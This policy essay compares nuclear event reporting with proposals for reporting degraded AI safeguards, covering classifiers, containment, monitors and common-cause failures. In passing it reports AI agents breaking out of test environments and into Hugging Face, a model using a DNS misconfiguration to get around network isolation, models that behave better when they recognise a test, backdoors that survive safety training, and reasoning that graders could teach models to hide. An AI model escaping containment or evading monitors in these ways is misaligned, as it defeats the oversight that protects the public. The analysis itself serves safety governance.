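The NRC's figure for Davis-Besse was 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. It accounted for the cavity, possible clogging of the emergency sump, which collects spilled cooling water so that pumps can recirculate it, and possible damage to the high-pressure pumps during recirculation. The plant would have relied on this equipment if the lining had burst, so an analysis that assumed the equipment worked would have missed part of the danger.

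The Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina got the same score for a condition it reported in 1991. Failed valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water from the reactor, and the high-pressure injection system had been unavailable for a whole refuelling cycle. As of July 2024, no event since Davis-Besse had reached the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

### The industry's objections

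When the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned in 2018 to abolish nonemergency telephone notifications, it did not challenge the 60-day written reports. The NRC answered each of its arguments in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Several companies told the agency that written reports were among their main sources for learning from other plants, while the telephone notices contained too little information to act on. So the dispute was mostly about how quickly plants should report, although one commenter wanted to abolish the written reports too.

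The institute's most practical complaint was that the calls take engineers away from fixing the plant. One commenter estimated that each licensee evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to be reportable. Licensees argue at length, internally and with the NRC, over words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could", and they later have to withdraw some notifications. The NRC partly agreed. Telling the agency about a press release takes little more than a phone call, but it accepted that unanalysed conditions can take far more work.

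The NRC used to receive hundreds of notifications a year about losses of emergency-response capability, such as failed communications equipment. After it endorsed clearer industry guidance in 2014, the number fell to 50 or 60 a year. The requirement stayed the same, which suggests that many of the earlier reports were trivial ones caused by a vague threshold.

The institute also claimed that the NRC had never taken prompt action to protect the public because of one of these calls. The NRC disagreed, pointing to 140 inspections it carried out in response to events between 2006 and 2018. For example, it decided within about 24 hours to send inspectors after both reactors at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland shut down unexpectedly in 2015. But the NRC didn't show that a telephone notice had prompted each of the 140 inspections, and the yearly number had fallen to four by 2018. Its two detailed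 examples, Calvert Cliffs and a storm that cut off power to the Pilgrim plant, both involved reactor shutdowns that staff could hardly miss, so they provide little evidence about whether a corroded part needs a phone call within eight hours.

The NRC had the better argument on voluntary reporting. The institute said that plants already tell the NRC inspectors stationed on site. The NRC replied that plants are not required to, and that an inspector might not hear about a Friday night event until Monday morning.

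### Who wants AI developers to report near misses?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants near-miss reporting to be compulsory. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to show gaps in current law. The EU, for example, doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public has learned of recent incidents only from researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves.

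GovAI would therefore extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, including near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they did. GovAI also wants trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The proposal might still not cover some silent failures. For example, if a misuse classifier was off for a month and nobody tried to exploit the gap, arguably no near miss occurred.

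Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine American industries, are more cautious. They separate "issues", conditions that can lead to an incident, from "incidents", which include near misses. In their scheme, a safeguard that has silently stopped working is an issue. They think reports of both can be useful, and note that the nuclear industry appears to collect both. But they warn that issue reports could overwhelm a system, especially if most are ordinary product complaints. They suggest that governments and industry bodies consider voluntary or mandatory near-miss reporting. In either case, they want no punishment for companies or people who report their own near misses.

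Fines may make companies more careful, but they also give companies a reason to report less. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability. To address this problem in American aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to participate, because these companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information.

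In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose that developers at first be required to report only clearly defined, high-severity events. Developers could report other events voluntarily until the agency was ready for more. They argue that broad criteria produce low-quality information and more unimportant reports than agencies can handle, and they note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. They also prefer reports triggered by actual events to reports triggered by a company's own estimate of a risk, because actual events leave the company less discretion. This is a good objection to requiring reports of degraded safeguards, since the company usually has to judge how much protection it has lost.

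But a narrow reporting scheme need not be limited to events that caused harm. Gailmard and colleagues count security breaches and safety-critical failures as high-severity events, so their scheme could cover some failures that hurt nobody. They also accept that voluntary systems miss events. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found the same problem in healthcare and recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

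Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, already have a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how they use it were unclear. The agreement may already help one developer learn of another's defect, but outsiders can't tell whether it does, and a regulator can't rely on it.

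### Does the argument work without a probability?

Nobody can do the Davis-Besse calculation for an AI safeguard. The NRC's models start from known ways of damaging a reactor core, but there is no accepted model of how a failed classifier leads to a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe also depends partly on whether someone dangerous happens to try to cause one while the classifier is down. Any figure comparable to 6 in 1,000 would be mostly guesswork.

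Without such a figure, a regulator will find it hard to judge whether a week without a classifier is worse than a test environment with a hole in it, or whether the industry is getting safer over time. The hospital numbers don't help much either, because Wei and Heim say only that AI near misses may be similarly valuable if they occur in similar proportions, and nobody knows whether they do. Small AI failures might also have different causes from a catastrophe, in which case developers could fix hundreds of them without making the catastrophe much less likely.

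But the NRC did much of its work on Davis-Besse without a probability estimate. It ordered the inspections at other plants in 2003, and in 2004 its staff still had only a preliminary analysis, which was out for peer review. An AI regulator could begin by asking, as the NRC's contractor does, which protection failed, how long it was down and what else would have prevented harm. It could also ask whether other developers rely on the same design.

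AI developers probably have the most to gain from answering that last question. If OpenAI or Anthropic had reported a weakness in its test environment before the 2026 breakouts, the other might have checked its own. But the report would have needed enough detail for another company to look for the weakness, and California's "short and plain statement" might not include that much.

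## Which AI safeguards could play the part of nuclear barriers?

A regulator that asks which protection failed has to know which protections were supposed to be working. The NRC can look these up in the safety analysis behind each nuclear plant's licence. AI developers have no comparable document that anyone outside the company has agreed to. Their safeguards that most closely resemble nuclear barriers are the containment of agents and the protection of a model's weights.

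10 CFR 50.73 uses the phrase "principal safety barriers" without defining it, but the fuel cladding, the pressure boundary and the containment share five features. Each holds in a defined hazard, the fission products. They stand in series, so fission products normally have to get past all three to reach the public. Each has a specified function, such as keeping leakage below a stated rate. Engineers can test that function without waiting for an accident. The licence depends on each barrier, because the safety analysis for the licence assumes that the barrier works.

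### Barriers, detectors and rules

Containment of agents fits the first four features well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now isolates models in its research systems. Sandboxes restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the cluster off from the internet. A developer can state the function in one sentence (no route to the live internet), and OpenAI tests it by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. Outsiders can test it too. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in October 2026 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

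Weight protections also contain something definite, since a copy of the weights has either left the company's systems or it hasn't. Testers can stage a theft to see whether the protections stop it, but the company may never notice a real theft because the original file stays in place.

A misuse classifier is a barrier only if it can block misuse, rather than just raise an alarm by flagging a conversation for someone to read later. OpenAI uses classifiers as alarms on its own agents. They inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Classifiers that block and classifiers that flag may use much the same technology, so a safety argument has to state what happens when the classifier detects possible misuse.

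Safety training is harder to match to a nuclear barrier because it changes how the model behaves but may leave the dangerous knowledge in place, whereas a metal tube encloses the fuel. It is also harder to test, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, while a fuel rod leaks in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training recommend that developers track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which three standard training techniques together failed to remove a "backdoor", meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try thousands of prompts and find nothing wrong.

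Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse among customers. Reasoning monitoring checks the written working that many models produce before they act or answer. Both produce warnings, but they hold nothing back unless somebody acts on them. Reasoning monitors also depend on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can make it do this less without any outward sign. OpenAI once accidentally let automated graders see some models' reasoning during training, which could have taught the models to leave out incriminating thoughts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's researchers found no easily measured effect on the grades, and that a score for how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant.

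Access controls and identity checks are mostly administrative. Software enforces them, but they depend on a decision about whom to trust, and they don't protect against an approved user who turns out to be dangerous.

| Safeguard | Kind | Defined hazard? | In series with others? | Specified function? | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment of agents | Barrier | Yes: an agent acting outside its test environment | Yes, often in nested layers | Yes: close off stated routes out | Yes, by trying to break out |
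| Weight protections | Barrier | Yes: a copy of the weights | Only partly: a thief who gets through avoids most of the others | Yes: keep the weights on approved systems | Yes, by staged theft, though a real theft may leave no trace |
| Misuse classifier that blocks | Barrier | Yes: listed kinds of dangerous content | Yes, with the model's own refusals | Yes: stop a stated share of that content | Yes, on sample requests |
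| Safety training | Partial barrier | Loosely: many kinds of harmful behaviour | Yes, with classifiers or containment | Only in general terms | Partly: the model may behave differently under test |
| Account monitoring | Detection | Loosely: patterns of misuse | No: it usually acts after requests have gone through | Yes, if the developer sets a detection rate and a response time | Yes, with planted accounts |
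| Monitoring of model reasoning | Detection | Loosely: signs of unwanted plans or actions | Only if an alert stops the model | Yes, on the same condition | Partly: the written reasoning may be incomplete |
| Access controls and identity checks | Administrative control | No: they select people | Yes: a user meets them first | Yes: admit only approved users | Yes, by audits and false applications |

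The table leaves out the licence because no safeguard would pass. The developer alone decides how much each one counts.

A safeguard that isn't a barrier can still matter enough to report. The NRC's rule covers the systems that shut a reactor down as well as the barriers around the fuel, and a monitor that can stop a model does a similar job, which includes acting quickly. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore have continued for an hour even if the process worked as designed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The slow part is now deciding whether to give that command.

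The label "administrative" also needs care. If an AI rule copied the nuclear exception for purely administrative provisions word for word, a company might use the exception to avoid reporting a broken identity check, even if that check was its main reason for thinking that only trustworthy people could use a dangerous capability.

### The list depends on the hazard

Suppose someone wants a model's help with a biological weapon and goes through the developer's website. He has to pass an identity check, get around the model's safety training and evade a classifier. Account monitoring may also catch him afterwards. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that people stay safe even if some fail.

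If he steals the weights, he can run the model on his own computers. The identity check, the classifier and both kinds of monitoring run on the developer's systems, so he avoids them all at once. Only the safety training comes with the model, and he can retrain the model. Dung and Mai describe research in which fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave across many unrelated subjects. That research wasn't an attempt to recover knowledge about weapons, but it shows how easily further training can upset good behaviour.

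Pressurised water reactors have a version of this problem. The thin tubes in their steam generators are part of the pressure boundary, and a ruptured tube can let radioactive water into steam pipes that lead out of the containment building. A single break can therefore breach the second barrier and bypass the third. When a component with several functions fails, the NRC requires the licensee event report to list the other systems or functions affected. A report of stolen weights would need a similar list, which would include nearly every safeguard the company has.

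Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one form of deployment, alongside access through a controlled interface. Once the weights are public, protecting them serves no further purpose, and the developer can't make anyone who downloads the model run a classifier. The only safeguards left are those built into the model, which are its safety training and any exclusion of dangerous material from its training data. If the safety training later proves weak, the developer can warn people and publish a better version, but it can't repair the copies already in use.

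The safeguards that matter for an agent inside OpenAI change with its stage of development. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). When employees start using the model for practical work, they can give it access to much more of the internet, as well as to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A hole in the network perimeter is therefore serious during training but may hardly matter later, when the company has deliberately opened much of the perimeter. A useful list of safeguards needs to give the hazard and the stage of development for each entry.

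### Who decides which safeguards count?

Companies have written their own substitutes for a licence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have published a frontier safety policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. At "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too. OpenAI writes the standard, decides whether the company has met it, and can revise it.

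California's law gives these policies some legal force, but their coverage can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both Californian and EU law, applies to covered models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal use in only some cases, and then only to risks from a model getting around oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, so an agreed standard may be coming. OpenAI has also proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor how the model works. But the proposal doesn't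 settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. To set the levels, OpenAI favours a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Reporting whatever weakens the argument

A reporting rule could work without a licence if each developer had to write its own safety argument and then report anything that undermined it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty of this kind for the United States. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose national security risks. It would then have to report "any event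 which weakens a claim" in that case within 24 hours of discovering it.

The national security case is a version of the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. At the top level, a developer might claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. A narrower claim supports this, for instance that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in a realistic setting. Evidence supports the narrower claim, such as a trial in which novices who used the model did no better than novices who didn't.

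In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model's guardrails are robust against jailbreaking, then finds that someone has used the model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. This weakens the claim, so the event is reportable, and the developer telephones the government agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid company and, twenty days after the report, starts to look for the cause. It finds a new jailbreak that gets past the model's classifier, then writes new tests based on it that developers must run before releasing models.

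In that story somebody was already planning an attack, but the rule applies even when nobody is. For a nuclear precedent, Ortega cites a Connecticut utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had been nonfunctional for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core would melt. A developer that found its classifier switched off would be in much the same position if its safety case relied on the classifier.

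Ortega prefers this rule to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Staff at an AI company may not be able to judge what could plausibly happen to a water treatment plant. They can more easily check an event against a claim they wrote themselves. The same reasoning favours nuclear-style reporting in general, since much of the hard thinking happens before anything breaks, when nobody is in a hurry.

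The proposal has gaps, and Ortega acknowledges most of them. It doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened. This is a serious omission because any new jailbreak slightly weakens a claim of robustness. The proposal covers only public deployment, so it would have missed the 2026 breakouts from test environments. It also leaves open whether and how the rule would apply to open-weight models, and how hard developers must look for incidents.

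It also rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, because a claim they never made can't be weakened. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before deployment and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would catch an actual attack that the developer hadn't foreseen, but it would do less to catch silent failures. If one of four safeguards stops working, the company can argue that the other three still keep the overall risk acceptable, so the broad claim remains true and there is nothing to report. To catch the failure, the agency would have to make the company name its safeguards and state what each is supposed to do.

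### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI proposed something similar after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but for now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

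The argument would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese summary of the guidelines, describes how OpenAI wants to check the argument. A member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument's claims.

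OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause all relevant runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This is very close to Ortega's trigger, but Ortega would have the developer tell the government within a day, while OpenAI's guidelines have the company stop work. OpenAI does promise to publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents and to notify affected third parties quickly. But if the company found and fixed a security flaw before any model used it, there might be no such incident, and outsiders might never hear of the flaw.

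Neither proposal would cover the period when a finished model is used inside the company, because Ortega deals with public deployment and OpenAI's guidelines deal with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November policy partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, but that review is also internal.

### Credited safeguards

Both proposals suggest focusing on credited safeguards, meaning those the developer relies on when it argues that a risk is acceptable. A credited safeguard is degraded if it performs worse than that argument assumes, whether or not harm followed. If OpenAI's safety case for a training run assumes that staff can stop the model within 35 seconds, and a drill takes ten minutes, the stop control is degraded. It is harder to decide how large a shortfall should be reportable, especially for safeguards that were never perfect.

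A safeguard is better identified as credited by asking whether the argument relies on it, even as a backup, than by removing it from the argument and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The removal test fails when a company has backups. Suppose a classifier and an identity check would each be enough to keep a risk acceptable. Removing only one would not change the conclusion, so neither would count as credited, and the company could lose both, one after the other, without ever failing to report a credited safeguard.

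Some helpful protections will fall outside the definition. At Davis-Besse, the thin steel lining that held the pressure was one of these, because its designers had not counted on it. An AI developer may likewise have an experimental monitor that it doesn't yet trust. It seems right to leave the monitor out of the reporting duty, because including it would give the developer a reason not to try it.

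Companies would again have an incentive to claim little. A company with six safeguards could credit only two, and failures of the other four would stay private. That tactic works only if somebody accepts a safety argument based on two safeguards. The NRC can refuse a licence when the analysis is inadequate, whereas the reviewers in OpenAI's scheme work for OpenAI. In the EU, the list of credited safeguards could go in the model report that signatories of the Code of Practice give the AI Office.

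The definition is narrower than Ortega's rule in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in new ways that existing tests didn't cover. A discovery like that weakens any claim in a safety case that the developer has considered all the important risks, even when every listed safeguard works as described. In nuclear terms, it is closer to an unanalysed condition than to a degraded barrier, so a reporting rule would need a separate ground for it.

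### When one cause defeats two layers

A safety argument that credits several safeguards usually depends on them failing at different times. Suppose a model's safety training and a misuse classifier each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, 0.01 per cent of dangerous requests get past both, or 100 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats both, perhaps a way of disguising a request. That shared cause alone lets through a tenth of 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. The rest of the misses, 0.9 per cent in each layer, still coincide only by chance. If $p$ is the miss rate of each layer and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

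$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

That is 1,080 requests in a million, almost 11 times as many as before, even though neither layer performs any worse when tested alone.

Adding a third layer hardly helps if the same cause defeats it too. If the third layer also has a 1 per cent miss rate, the number of requests that get through falls only from about 1,080 in a million to about 1,000. Three fully independent layers would let through one. A company can therefore add safeguards and describe its defences as deeper while barely reducing the risk.

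Developers can partly measure this by taking the test requests that got past the first layer and counting how many also get past the second. If the layers are independent, the second should miss about 1 in 100 of these requests. In the example above, it would miss about 11 in 100. The result covers only the kinds of request in the test set, and an attacker will look for other kinds. But if developers multiply the layers' separate miss rates in a safety case without testing the layers together, they are assuming the most important number, which is how often the second layer misses a request that the first has missed.

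Dung and Mai make the same point with more extreme figures. If ten techniques each have a 0.1 probability of failing and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see which techniques share weaknesses. Three of the techniques are easy to add to today's training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai find that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it. Other pairs overlap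 less. Debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses, although both could fail if the model generalised badly from its training.

Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory and based on reasoning about the techniques, and they stress how uncertain it is. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that operate outside the model. So the analysis doesn't show how often a classifier and safety training fail together, but it suggests that a developer who uses several similar training methods should count them as one safeguard in the safety case.

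Safeguards can also fail together because of ordinary computing infrastructure. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a gap in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get around network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. If one setting can open a way out of a containment system, a safety case shouldn't count the system's components as separate barriers. OpenAI seems to have recognised the danger of shared components earlier, since the changes it described in August included removing potentially vulnerable services that different parts of its research systems shared.

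The Control Room shows that the choice isn't always simple. OpenAI built it into the systems that run its models, so it doesn't depend on each research team making its own stop button work. This removes many separate ways to fail, but one fault in the central control could disable it for every research run.

A single cause can even affect successive models. In its review of the accidental grading, Redwood Research warns that if the affected model had become misaligned in ways its reasoning didn't reveal, the misalignment could spread to later models trained partly on its outputs. A company that used one of those later models to monitor another would then have two safeguards with the same hidden flaw.

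The NRC's criterion on single causes would apply fairly well to AI. The duty to report could apply when one cause degrades two or more credited safeguards assumed to be independent in the safety argument. An update that disconnected both the classifier and account monitoring would qualify, even if engineers restored them within an hour and nobody misused the model in the meantime.

Nuclear reports must also identify the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed. The AI equivalent would be the name and version of the underlying model or software. Another developer whose classifier was built on the same model could then check that classifier.

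The nuclear exception for shared dependencies that follow from the approved design would need rewriting for AI. Nobody approves an AI developer's design, so the company could claim that almost any shared dependency was expected, even after it had caused trouble. The exception could instead cover only dependencies that the safety case had already declared and accounted for in its estimate of the joint miss rate.

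## How degraded must an imperfect safeguard be before it is reportable?

A misuse classifier never blocks every dangerous request, and safety training never produces a model that refuses all of them. Nuclear barriers also always fail to some extent, and a plant's licence sets limits on how much failure is acceptable. The objection that a duty to report degraded safeguards would have AI developers reporting constantly rests on the mistaken idea that a steel containment, unlike an AI safeguard, either holds or fails.

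### The leaks that a nuclear licence allows

The NRC's *Facility Operating License* for Watts Bar Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in Tennessee, lets the containment leak up to 0.25 per cent of its air by weight each day at the pressure of a serious accident. A single air lock may contribute at most a twentieth of that. When the plant first starts up after a leak test, overall leakage must be no more than three-quarters of the limit, presumably to leave room for wear before the next test. If the containment becomes inoperable while the reactor is running, staff have one hour to restore it before they must begin shutting down.

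Steam generator tubes also have limits, and the NRC's *Issue 163 Multiple Steam Generator Tube Leakage* gives the typical ones. A plant must plug or repair a tube once a flaw is deeper than 40 per cent of the wall, a limit that allows for measurement error and for growth of the flaw before the next inspection. It must shut down promptly if more than 150 gallons a day leak through the tubes. The accident analysis assumes a much bigger leak. For Watts Bar Unit 2, the *Response to NRC Draft Questions on Technical Specifications* describes an analysis of a broken steam pipe that assumes the affected generator leaks 1 gallon a minute, or 1,440 gallons a day, almost ten times the typical shutdown limit.

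A tube that has passed its repair limit isn't necessarily reportable. Emmett Murphy, an engineer at the NRC, describes how the agency moved from prescribing specific measures to requiring plants to show periodically that their tubes meet criteria for strength and leakage. In Supplement 2, the NRC applies the same criteria to reporting. If a plant finds a tube it should have plugged, the barrier isn't seriously degraded as long as the tubes still meet the criteria for strength and for leakage in an accident.

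The case of the 300 punctured rods shows why a fixed limit might not be enough for fuel cladding. A plant could be well inside a limit on iodine in its cooling water while its cladding was in far worse condition than anyone expected. An older version of the technical specifications for the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, in the NRC's records, required action when the water contained iodine equivalent to more than 0.25 microcuries of iodine-131 per gram. The reactor with the punctured rods averaged 0.025 microcuries per millilitre towards the end of its operating cycle, roughly a tenth of Robinson's limit, although the two measures differ slightly because the limit also counts other forms of iodine.

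A containment that leaks slightly more than these limits allow is reportable because the plant is no longer in the condition that its licence assumes, even if the public is not suddenly in danger. One NRC study found that allowable containment leakage could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred without much effect on the estimated radiation risk to the population from a severe accident. An AI rule could likewise set its threshold at the miss rate where the developer's own argument no longer holds, without having to identify the rate at which a catastrophe becomes likely.

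Limits for AI safeguards have a weaker basis than nuclear limits, since nobody can convert a classifier's miss rate into expected harm. The failures also differ in kind, because a containment that leaks 0.25 per cent a day releases a small fraction of its contents, while a classifier that misses one harmful request in 200 may let one person get a complete answer.

### Operable or inoperable

The NRC's *Operability Guidance* defines the limits in the technical specifications as the lowest performance that safe operation requires. When a plant doesn't meet a limit, it must shut down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. But it often isn't obvious whether equipment has fallen below its limit. For example, a generator may have a hot bearing and still start every time.

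Nuclear plants use an operability determination to decide whether degraded equipment still counts as operable. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019) explains the process to inspectors. A licensed senior operator on shift decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" (licensees may instead say "reasonable expectation") that the equipment can perform its specified safety function. The evidence must support a high degree of confidence, but not certainty, so equipment can remain operable even after it has become more likely to fail.

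Once an operator has declared equipment operable, everyone may assume that it stays operable until evidence suggests otherwise, and surveillance tests support this assumption. The assumption no longer holds if a condition substantively affects how the equipment works, or would do so in an emergency. A question from an inspector isn't enough to end it. Once the assumption no longer holds, the licensee has to give new grounds for relying on the equipment, such as tests, analysis, experience from earlier events and engineering judgment. If the equipment has failed a surveillance test or plainly can't work, the operator skips this process and declares it inoperable.

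The operator might conclude that the generator with the hot bearing is still operable. An inspector who disagrees needs technical evidence the operator did not consider, such as a rising temperature trend or a lower temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual.

Much of this would suit AI safeguards. The NRC treats equipment as either operable or inoperable, so a plant can't call it "under investigation" for six months while continuing to rely on it. The plant must also judge operability on the assumption that the emergency happens. A developer under the same rule couldn't defend a broken classifier by saying that nobody had tried to misuse the model. Equipment counts as operable only if its supporting systems work, so a good pump without cooling water is inoperable. Similarly, a classifier that performs perfectly in tests would be inoperable if a routing fault kept customers' requests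 from reaching it.

The presumption of operability is harder to transfer to AI safeguards. A pump that passed its test last month does much the same job this month, but a safeguard has to handle requests that people keep phrasing in new ways, and developers update the models behind it. A good test result should therefore expire sooner for a classifier than for a pump.

### How developers measure safeguards

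Developers and outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, use four main measures of how well a safeguard works. The miss rate is the share of dangerous test requests that get through. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Coverage is the share of real traffic that the safeguard screens. The fourth measure is the number of hours experts need to defeat the safeguard.

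False refusals matter mainly to customers, but a sudden drop in them can also be a warning. A developer can reduce false refusals by making a classifier less strict, so unless someone has improved the classifier, it may also be blocking fewer dangerous requests.

Calculating a miss rate requires deciding whether each answer was harmful, and language models increasingly make that decision. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated methods of grading attempts to get past safeguards. Five of them rely on language models, and their performance can change with the model used as judge. The study therefore used the same judge for all five, an uncensored model, because ordinary models sometimes refuse to process the harmful text they are supposed to grade. A developer that replaced its grading model could see its miss rate change even if the safeguard stayed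 the same.

The standard for a harmful answer also varies. That study counts partly successful attempts as successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers Anthropic's classifiers, counts a response only if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A slightly useful answer could count as a miss under the first standard but not the second, so a regulator can't compare two companies' miss rates without knowing how each graded the answers.

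Grading errors can be larger than the change a developer is looking for. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people checked an automated grader's results on 600 attempts to get past models' safeguards. The grader missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attempts and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed ones. In biology it missed a third of the successes. These figures are uncertain because the checkers were experts in red-teaming rather than in biology or chemistry, and because much of the sample was chosen to have equal numbers of attempts the grader had passed and failed, which may not match ordinary testing.

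Suppose a developer used a grader with these error rates on 1,000 dangerous prompts, and 5 of them got past the safeguard. The grader would find about 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 23 others, for a total of 27. If the true number rose to 12, the total would rise to about 32. A count of this size varies by about 5 through chance alone, so the developer could easily overlook that the safeguard's miss rate had more than doubled. Having people check every flagged answer and a sample of the rest would fix this.

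Expert hours measure how much effort an attack takes rather than how often ordinary requests get through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers look for a single strategy that produces detailed answers to all eight target questions. They report their own development time, so the figure depends on their honesty and skill. It is also poorly suited to weekly monitoring, because a fall from 100 hours to 20 might only mean that a better tester joined.

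Hours of testing can still support a limited claim. If testers spend 300 hours without success, and every hour has the same chance of success, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than about one per 100 hours. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, since testers learn as they go.

### Twelve misses where five were expected

Now suppose that a developer's safety case credits a classifier with a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. Staff send it 1,000 dangerous prompts, check the grading by hand, and find 12 misses. They expected 5. If the true miss rate is still 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting 12 or more is

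$$P(X \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \binom{1000}{k}\, 0.005^{k}\, 0.995^{1000-k} \approx 0.005$$

which is about 1 in 190. The developer can't be sure that the classifier has become worse, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent, and even the bottom of that range is above the credited figure. Under something like the NRC's standard, it would be hard to argue that staff still had a high degree of confidence in the claim.

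The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If all 12 misses used the same disguise, the developer has found one specific weakness in the classifier. That may be more serious than a general decline, because anyone who knows the disguise can use it repeatedly.

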